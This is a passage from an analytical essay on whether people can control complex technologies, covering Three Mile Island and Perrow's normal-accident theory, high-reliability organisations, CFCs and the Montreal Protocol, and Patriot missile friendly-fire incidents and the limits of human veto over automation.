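Backups also protect less than they seem to. Suppose an aircraft has three engines, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight.

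chance that all three fail, if the failures are independent = (1/10,000)³ = 1 in a trillion

chance that all three fail, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause = 1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100,000

The shared cause makes a triple failure ten million times more likely. An airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Three Mile Island had three emergency feedwater pumps, but closed valves on both of the pipes they fed made all three useless for eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission could not establish why the valves were closed. Workers may have left them shut after a test two days earlier, or somebody may have closed them by mistake afterwards, in the control room or elsewhere in the plant.

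Perrow adds that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite forms of organisation. In a complex system, the people on the spot must be free to investigate and improvise, because nobody can write instructions for an unforeseen failure. In a tightly coupled system, there is no time for this, and operators in one area affect what happens in others, so everyone has to follow orders and drills from the centre. A plant with both features therefore needs its operators to use their own judgement and also to follow central orders.

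Three Mile Island illustrates both sides of this dilemma. The crew cut the emergency cooling because they followed a drill that did not fit the situation, and they could do so only because they were free to override an automatic system that was responding correctly. But the two demands need not apply to the same decision. A company could forbid operators to cut the emergency cooling until certain readings were safe, and leave them free to investigate everything else.

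It is also hard to say which accidents count as evidence for Perrow's theory. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a normal accident as one that happens although everyone tries very hard to play safe. He says that the disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 were not normal accidents, because management failures caused them. At Fukushima, the company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. But the companies at Three Mile Island had also neglected warnings and trained the operators badly, so the accident that inspired the theory may not fit this definition. If the theory excludes every accident with bad management behind it, few may be left to test it on, because investigators nearly always find some.

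### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, took the opposite approach and studied "high-reliability organisations", their term for organisations that did dangerous work with few disasters. They spent time on American aircraft carriers and with air traffic controllers and the managers of an electricity grid.

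*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticises this work and lists four features to which its researchers attributed the organisations' good safety records. The organisations made both safety and performance goals, and their members agreed on them. They had spare people and equipment. They learned from near misses and imagined accidents as well as real ones. They also combined a clear chain of command with freedom to act on the spot, which is meant to solve Perrow's dilemma. For example, an aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

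That solution works partly because calling off a landing is simple and usually safe, as the pilot can fly round and try again. A reactor has no equally simple and safe way to abort, because it still needs cooling after an emergency shutdown.

Dulac and colleagues also object to how Roberts identified high-reliability organisations. She asked how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and counted it as highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. But a plant that could fail at any second has 86,400 chances to fail each day, so it would qualify on its first day. Accidents per landing or per flight would be a better measure, and by that standard carrier landings are relatively dangerous.

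Their main objection is that the organisations were not really complex or tightly coupled. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that the staff knew almost everything technical about their work. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart so that they have time to correct mistakes, and they divide the sky into sectors that affect each other as little as possible. The researchers also observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather.

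This objection is fair, but it makes Perrow's theory even harder to test. If critics can reclassify safe organisations as simple or loosely coupled, and Perrow can attribute disasters to bad management, no record of accidents could count against the theory. A proper test would require rating the complexity and coupling of many systems before counting their accidents.

But air traffic control shows that people can change these features. Perrow himself thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic less complex and less tightly coupled. The people who divided up the airspace controlled how far a mistake would spread, even though they could not foresee every mistake a controller would make.

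### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The armed forces seemed to support the Berkeley view, because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and many backups, and there had been no accidental nuclear war.

Sagan found many near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. Pilots were already heading for the runway when an officer drove out and flashed his car's lights to stop them.

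This is close to what Perrow described, because a harmless event and a hidden wiring fault interacted in a system designed for speed. Sagan also found that the armed forces often learned little from such incidents, because secrecy and fear of blame discouraged people from reporting them. He concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's view better than the Berkeley group's.

Defenders of high reliability can point out that somebody stopped the fighters. Each near miss involves both a failure and a correction that worked, and counting near misses does not show how close any of them came to war. But it is hard to credit good management with a success that depended on an officer reaching the runway in time in a car that was not part of any planned safeguard. The Berkeley researchers had not promised perfect safety, and La Porte later called such organisations "unlikely, demanding, and at risk"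 in the title of an article.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools mistakenly treat accidents as chains of failures. An accident can happen when every part works. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, probably because its legs produced a false landing signal as they unfolded during the descent, and the software responded by shutting down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how one would affect the other. If accidents were simply chains of failures, people could prevent them only with more reliable parts, backups or barriers, and Perrow would be right that these have limits.

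As Dulac and colleagues explain, Leveson's method starts from constraints, which are conditions that the whole system must always meet. For a reactor, one constraint is that water must cover the core. Engineers then work out who or what enforces each constraint at every level, from the valves and operators to the company and the regulator, and what information each of them needs. At Three Mile Island, the operators had no direct way to tell whether water covered the core.

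This is a good reply to the problem of 166 million combinations. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Likewise, an operator who can see that the core is losing water can add more without knowing which valve has stuck, just as the manager in an Indian mill could correct her stock of yarn without a law for predicting deliveries.

The method also covers safeguards that weaken over time. In Walkerton, a town in Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had earlier closed its water-testing laboratory. The private laboratories that took over had no duty to report contamination to the ministry responsible, so officials would not have known about it even if every laboratory had done its tests perfectly.

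Dulac and colleagues also argue that engineers can often make a system safer by simplifying it, for instance by replacing a dangerous material or loosening the links between parts. They think Perrow missed this because he considered only redundancy. That is a little unfair, since his 2012 essay recommends dividing systems into modules so that failures do not spread. He thought existing nuclear plants could not be divided this way and should close.

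The evidence for Leveson's approach is weak. The approach explains past accidents well, but almost any method can do that once investigators know what happened. Dulac and colleagues list organisations that have used it, from the Space Shuttle programme to a Boston hospital, but do not compare accident rates with and without it. The people who enforce the constraints also rely on gauges, valves and rules that can interact in unexpected ways. Leveson's method may make accidents much rarer, but the evidence does not show that they can be eliminated.

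### American reactors after 1979

After the accident, the NRC required better training, clearer instruments and more reliable relief valves. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and the industry set up its own body to police standards. Plants also began to share information about faults. Had they done so earlier, the engineer's warning might have reached the operators.

Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reported industry figures showing that automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. The NRC counted about 50 in the financial year 2007, when there were about 104 reactors. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade site's compilation of reports to the regulator, shows a peak of 69 in 2013 and an average of 41 a year from 2021 to 2025. With about 94 reactors now running, that is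 about one shutdown per reactor every two years. NukeWorker also counts shutdowns that operators start by hand, which the other figures seem to leave out, so the improvement since 2007 may be larger than it looks.

Every unplanned shutdown begins with a disturbance, and some disturbance has to start an accident.

accidents per year = disturbances per year × chance that a disturbance becomes an accident

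If one disturbance in 10,000 becomes a serious accident, the country can expect an accident every 25 years with 400 disturbances a year, and every 250 years with 40. Perrow claims that the chance of a disturbance becoming a serious accident can never be zero. Even if that is true, managers can still make accidents ten times rarer by preventing nine in ten disturbances.

But the chance may not have stayed the same. Owners have a strong financial reason to prevent shutdowns, because a reactor takes about 11 days on average to return to full power, and they may have eliminated the simple shutdowns first. At Three Mile Island, the scram worked and the trouble came afterwards. The NRC has a separate indicator for shutdowns with complications, which is closer to what Perrow had in mind. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the industry's lobby group, proposes abolishing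 it. He argues that inspectors look into every unplanned shutdown anyway and that the indicator's threshold is not based on calculated risk. Both points are reasonable, but without the indicator outsiders would find it harder to see how often a shutdown goes wrong.

More direct measures give mixed results. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) says that the average number of significant events a year has been almost zero for more than 25 years. The NRC also tracks "precursors", events or faults that made core damage more likely. Over a recent decade their number fell, but there was no clear trend in the most important ones, which carried at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage. These may be as common as before, or there may have been too few of them to show a trend.

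No American power reactor has melted since 1979. By now the plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year. If meltdowns happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in 4,000 reactor-years is:

| True rate of meltdowns | For 100 reactors, one every | Chance of none in 4,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 reactor-years | 10 years | 2% |
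| 1 in 4,000 reactor-years | 40 years | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 100 years | 67% |

The record is therefore good evidence against a meltdown every decade, but we can't use it to determine whether to expect one every 40 years or every 100. It also can't refute Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, because an inevitable accident may take centuries to happen. But that makes his claim weaker than it sounds, because it gives no frequency, which people need to know when deciding whether to build a plant.

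### Applying the four tests

The operators' choices affected the outcome. The Kemeny Commission found that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if they had closed the backup valve early or left the emergency pumps on. The evidence that people's choices mattered is stronger here than what historians have for Chile, because engineers can calculate what the water would have done. But the operators did not control the reactor, despite their large effect on it, because their choices made the outcome worse.

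Whether control was reliable depends on the goal. The plant kept dangerous amounts of radiation away from the public even during the accident, but it failed to keep its core intact, which was damaged within hours, about three months after the plant entered commercial service. For American reactors as a whole, the accident rate is low and we can estimate its upper limit, so the claim that they are under control is an approximation in the strict sense, though the margin of error is still wide.

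The crew corrected their mistake after two hours and 22 minutes, too late to prevent damage to the core. The industry had much longer to act on the engineer's memorandum and didn't. It corrected many of its faults after the accident, and the fall in shutdowns suggests that this worked, although there was no comparison group of plants that carried on as before. Correcting faults only after a partial meltdown is tolerable if the building holds the radiation in, but it would not be if the first serious failure killed thousands of people.

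One test of control is whether a system responds when its operators' aim changes, and the plant passes it only in a narrow sense. The control rods stopped the chain reaction in seconds, but operators could not stop the fuel from giving off heat, so they had to keep cooling a reactor that no longer produced electricity. Workers finished removing the damaged fuel in January 1990.

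## Chlorofluorocarbons and the direction of technology

The crew at Three Mile Island had to run a plant that other people had designed. Steering the development of a technology is a different task, because nobody knows in advance where the technology will lead. The companies that put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and spray cans did not know that these gases would thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. By the time chemists worked this out, industries worldwide depended on CFCs. Governments got rid of nearly all of them anyway, which makes CFCs a good test of the claim that nobody controls where technology goes.

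### Technology as evolution

Edward Lee, an engineer at Berkeley who has worked on software for forty years, used to see his programs as his own creations. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution*, an article about his 2020 book of that name, he compares this to taking pride in a bag of groceries he has carried home, as if farmers, lorry drivers and shops had nothing to do with it. He coined "digital creationism" for the belief that every feature of a technology comes from a deliberate decision.

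Lee thinks technology evolves, with engineers as the source of mutations. A programmer makes a small change to a mass of existing languages, libraries and tools, and the change spreads if people adopt it. The technology also changes its users, who then influence the next version, so the two evolve together. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), Lee borrows the French philosopher Alain's example of Breton fishing boats. Builders copy the boats that come back, and bad boats sink before anyone can copy them, so the sea in a sense selects the designs.

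Lee argues that we aren't losing control of technology, because we never had it. He doubts that there is even a "we" to have it, since he finds it absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. He expects laws against specific technologies to fail. In his view, privacy laws have done little because lawmakers tried to change companies and forgot about users, who give up their privacy even when the small print warns them. But he doesn't want people to stop trying. Just as gentle nudges can turn even a supertanker, he says, governments can nudge the development of technology with incentives, penalties and education.

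But a captain who turns a supertanker that way is in control of it. Lee has shown that nobody designs a technology from top to bottom, but top-to-bottom design is a much higher standard for control than setting a goal and reliably reaching it.

Evolution leaves room for control too. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders of pigeons and other animals, who do not produce the mutations but choose which animals reproduce. Governments can select technologies in a similar way. Suppose that 1% of new refrigerators use a new gas and the other 99% use CFCs, and that the ratio of new to old changes by a factor *s* every year:

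ratio after *n* years = (1/99) × *sⁿ*

If the new gas is more expensive, *s* might be 0.9, and the new gas slowly disappears. If a tax or quota on CFCs raises *s* to 1.5, the new gas catches up with CFCs in a little over 11 years and has 99% of the market after about 23. The officials who set the tax don't need to know how to make the new gas, but somebody has to have invented it, because selection can only work on gases that already exist.

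Lee's argument is strongest where the comparison with breeders fails. People who depend on a technology may vote or lobby to stop a government from restricting it, but pigeons have no such way to resist a breeder. Still, Lee's (2024) claim in *Are We In Control?* is more cautious and allows for partial control. He says that a chaotic evolutionary process plays a major role in technology and asks to what extent humans are in control.

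### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people worried about smog and congestion, they had built whole suburbs for drivers.

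Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to assume they might be wrong and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He also wanted them to look for signs of error, keep alternatives available and favour technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix.

Suppose refrigerator makers can choose between two gases, each with a 10% chance of serious hidden harm. Replacing gas A would cost £50 billion because every refrigerator would need a new design, while replacing gas B would cost £5 billion. But B costs £2 billion more at the start.

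expected extra cost of A = 0.1 × £50 billion = £5 billion

expected extra cost of B = £2 billion + 0.1 × £5 billion = £2.5 billion

B is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 2/45, or about 4.4%, so the manufacturers only have to judge whether the chance is higher than that. Collingridge would probably object that nobody can put a probability on a harm that nobody has thought of. He'd be right, but the manufacturers don't need an exact figure to make this judgment.

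But somebody has to pay the extra £2 billion, and a company that does may lose its customers to a rival that chose A. If that happens, everybody comes to depend on the rival's gas.

### From safe refrigerant to the Montreal Protocol

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. In 1928, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found that CFCs made good refrigerants that were not toxic and did not burn. By every test then available, CFCs were safer. Manufacturers later also used them in air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays. As late as 1973, the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic, wrote with two colleagues that such gases posed no conceivable hazard.

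Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described the hazard a year later. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are stable, but that stability also means almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where, about 20 km up, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom helps turn ozone into ordinary oxygen and comes out of the reactions unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

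The first half of Collingridge's dilemma fits this history well, since it took 46 years for anyone to see the danger. The second half fits less well, because spray cans were easy to change and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Refrigerators and foams were harder to change, and the producers disputed the science. In 1985, British scientists described a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a huge region where ozone fell very low every spring.

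In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set a binding timetable for cutting the production and use of these chemicals. Perfil's *Qué es el Protocolo de Montreal* explains that developing countries got longer deadlines and help from a fund that richer countries pay into. At first, rich countries only had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

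The parties can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list without waiting for each country to ratify the change. That made the treaty fairly easy to correct, as Collingridge advised, and the parties could start with weak limits and strengthen them as the evidence improved. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, they have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

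The gases themselves are much harder to correct. The Associated Press (2018) reported that natural processes remove about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. Even if all emissions stopped, half of it would remain after 34 years. In the 2022 scientific assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, researchers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continued. The full report of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere.

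The size of the hole varies with the weather. It was small in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually weak weather systems left the winds around Antarctica strong. Paul Newman, a University of Maryland scientist who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million km² larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak (NOAA, 2026). Its actual average was 25 million km², so the treaty made a substantial difference even in a bad year.

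### The return of CFC-11

By 2006, countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, though the leaks should have been declining. But in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that the concentration of CFC-11 at remote measuring stations had dropped at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half.

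The concentration was still falling, so anyone who checked only that would have concluded that nothing was wrong. To see why the speed of the fall matters, suppose, in round figures, that the air holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and that each year natural processes remove 2% of it while old equipment leaks 60,000 tonnes.

change in a year = emissions − 2% of the amount in the air

without new production = 60,000 − 100,000 = −40,000 tonnes

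with 13,000 tonnes of new emissions = 73,000 − 100,000 = −27,000 tonnes

A 22% increase in emissions slows the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 by about a third, which makes the increase easier to detect. But the fall could also slow without anybody breaking the rules, for example if winds carried less CFC-11 up to where ultraviolet light destroys it.

Two other observations pointed to new emissions. The concentration was higher in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, and the difference grew by 50%, which suggested a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with other industrial chemicals. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, give or take 5,000, an increase of about 25%. Their more detailed simulations confirmed the rise but indicated that changes in the stratosphere might have made it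 look up to twice as large as it was. The increase did not seem to come from past production, so they suspected that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

To find the source, researchers used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are downwind of industrial East Asia. Plumes of polluted air show up as spikes in the stations' readings, and the CFC-11 spikes grew after 2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how the researchers fed weather data into computer models to work out how the plumes had travelled. In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues' *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes, mainly from around the provinces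 of Shandong and Hebei. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, the region's emissions had roughly doubled, from 6,400 to 13,400 tonnes, and the increase accounted for 40 to 60% of the global rise.

The Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly 52,000, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes. Nobody can prove that the publicity and inspections caused the drop, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a large fall so soon after the discovery.

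Some of the damage was still to come by then, because foam releases the gas slowly over many years. By 2020, the unreported production had left an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and equipment, equal to between two and fourteen years of global emissions at the 2019 rate. The 2019 study *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the extra gas had probably had very little effect on ozone so far. If most of it had gone into foam and production had taken another ten years to stop, recovery would have come about two years later. EFCTC, a trade body for fluorocarbon producers, said in 2018 that the effect would not be significant even if the emissions continued. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the independent estimate is not far from its view.

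The other half or so of the global rise is harder to explain. The stations in Korea and Japan can't detect emissions from everywhere in the world, and many regions in the global South have no station near enough to trace a plume. In November 2026, the parties to the treaty discussed building more stations there, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on matters such as how host countries would operate them.

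### Substitutes and exemptions

Manufacturers first replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which do less harm to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete it. HFCs solved the problem the treaty addressed, but many warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the parties agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which calls for cutting HFCs by more than 80% over several decades. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By September 2026, 174 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026).

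This partly supports Lee. A rule against one gas did not reduce the demand for refrigeration and air conditioning, and industry met that demand with the next gas available. But CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty reduced warming even before Kigali, although the substitutes offset some of that benefit.

Exemptions have caused a second problem. The treaty does not limit chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, meaning raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators had assumed that only 0.5% would leak out and that use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's finding that use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that leakage is nearer 3.6%. A forecast made in 2000 that assumed level use and 0.5%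 leakage would therefore have underestimated 2024 emissions by a factor of about 19 (2.63 × 3.6/0.5). At current rates, these emissions could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, several times the delay that the illegal CFC-11 might have caused.

Official records can also be badly wrong. For carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical, two estimates from industrial data put China's 2014 emissions at 5,100 and 7,300 tonnes. Two estimates from air measurements were 18,200 and 26,500 tonnes, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. A similar gap exists for HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that emissions from eastern China fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, a smaller reduction than governments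 had promised. In 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily.

Some harmful chemicals are not on the treaty's list. One is dichloromethane, a solvent that also carries chlorine to the stratosphere. If its emissions stay near their 2019 level, they could delay the recovery of Antarctic ozone by about five years compared with no emissions, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. In Ashby's terms, the chemical industry can produce new disturbances faster than 198 governments can agree on responses.

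### Why CFCs were a favourable case

A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. The American firm DuPont made about a quarter, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop. Governments could find these factories and count what they produced. The large producers could also hope to profit from selling the substitutes, so they had less reason to resist. If CFCs had come from millions of small workshops, the same treaty would have been far harder to enforce, a difficulty that the foam makers of eastern China partly illustrate.

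Substitutes existed or were within reach for most uses, so Collingridge's second problem, the difficulty of changing an entrenched technology, was smaller than it looked. Households could keep using refrigerators as before and change only the gas, which is much easier than moving everyone out of the suburbs.

Violations of the rules were also easy to detect, although the gases' persistence made mistakes slow to repair. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world, so a few dozen instruments can measure how much people emit without relying on their reports. Most technologies can't be monitored this way. For example, you can't check whether a company has kept its promise to pause AI training by sampling the air.

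The history of CFCs fits Lee's general picture fairly well. No one foresaw what CFCs would do, engineers and customers spread them without a plan, and each correction led to new problems. The exception is his claim that outlawing specific technologies will not be effective, since governments outlawed this one and nearly eliminated it. Lee could reply that he meant digital technology, which changes faster and changes its users more, and that the treaty's funds and penalties were nudges. But if a nudge can remove 99.5% of a group of chemicals from use around the world, "nudge" means much the same as "control". His objection that 7.8 billion people cannot control anything together also overlooks institutions. A few hundred officials negotiated on their behalf and could set goals, measure results and change the rules.

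Like Hayek's gardener, they controlled a general pattern. They could decide to eliminate CFCs, but not exactly what would replace them.

### Applying the four tests

The treaty clearly made a difference, although no one can observe a world without it. The evidence comes from physics and chemistry, as it did at Three Mile Island. In 2009, Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The 3% growth rate is the weakest assumption, since some countries and companies would have cut their emissions without a treaty. But they would have had to cut them almost to zero to protect the ozone layer as well as the treaty did.

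On reliability, the parties set dates and quantities that anyone could check, which Chile's government had failed to do. They met the target for CFCs with a small error that scientists could measure. It is therefore a good approximation to say that governments control CFCs, but a rougher one to say that they control damage to the ozone layer, because of the feedstocks and unlisted chemicals.

Correcting the rise in CFC-11 took about six years, from the start of the new emissions to their collapse in 2019. That was soon enough because ozone responds so slowly, but it would be far too late in a reactor that can melt in two hours. The parties have been less successful with HFC-23 and carbon tetrachloride, where the measurements also don't match the records but show less clearly who is responsible.

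This case provides the best evidence of a change of aim among the cases so far. Governments created the treaty to protect ozone, and 29 years later they used the same meetings, fund and reporting system to protect the climate from gases that do not harm ozone. They had to negotiate a separate amendment to do so, and ten years later 24 of the 198 parties had not ratified it.

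## Patriot missile batteries and the human veto

Governments took about six years to correct the rise in CFC-11, but the crew of a US Patriot missile battery had about a minute to notice an error by their computer during the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The computer had misclassified a British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew didn't realise this and shot the aircraft down. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. People often propose to keep fast automated systems under control by letting someone veto what they do, but the Patriot crews had a veto and didn't use it in either case.

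### How a battery fires

A Patriot battery tracks airborne objects by radar, and its computer classifies them as aircraft, ballistic missiles or other threats. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with a human override. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve before the battery fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

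Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He learned from a Raytheon engineer that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, so its computer has more chances to make a mistake. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

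That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for people to manage each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of relying on it, but he couldn't persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to an air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun its descent when the missile hit it. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might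 have, so they were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The battery crew sent a signal asking the object to identify itself as a friend and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen.

The Ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. They may be counting from different moments.

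The crew lacked several things that might have stopped them. The Ministry's inquiry reported most of these, and *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how military software contributes to accidents, reported the one about tests.

| What might have saved the Tornado | Why the crew did not have it |
|---|---|
| A reply to the encrypted friend-or-foe signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning |
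| A reply to a second, unencrypted signal | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Knowing that the computer could take aircraft for missiles | Tests had revealed this, but the Army left it out of operators' training |
| Waiting a little longer | Instructors taught crews to fire early and trust the system |

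The Ministry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So the veto would have worked, but the information the crew had gave them no reason to use it.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

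On 2 April, two F/A-18s were passing Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported a missile, and the command centre agreed. A second battery then detected the same object and concluded that it was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. They killed one of the pilots, Nathan White.

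Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. If Hawley is right, the safeguard that commanders had added after the first accident meant that an order to prepare the launchers caused one to fire.

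The second battery's report was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist. When two batteries agree because of this interference, the second report adds no evidence to the first.

### A rare mistake among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as certain successes and the ninth as probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot batteries shot down two of the aircraft.

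friendly aircraft shot down per sortie = 2/41,000, or about 1 in 20,000

share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft = 2/11, or about 18%

Both figures describe the same performance. The system almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, but there were so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles that nearly a fifth of its targets were friendly. A crew who knew only the first figure would trust the classification on their screen, which the second figure would give them reason to check.

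Checking targets can also let real missiles through. Suppose operators had examined all 11 targets and rejected half of the false ones, but also a tenth of the real missiles.

aircraft saved = 0.5 × 2 = 1

missiles let through = 0.1 × 9 = 0.9

A mistaken veto could let a missile hit a crowded camp and kill far more people than the three airmen who died. A veto is worth having only if the person using it can tell good targets from bad ones well enough. But the crews got most of their information from the computer they were supposed to check.

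### Why monitoring is hard

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained much of this difficulty twenty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, but they leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. They also ask people to watch the machine, although Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

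Operators also lose skills they do not use, so they are out of practice when the machine fails and they need those skills most. If engineers chose a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

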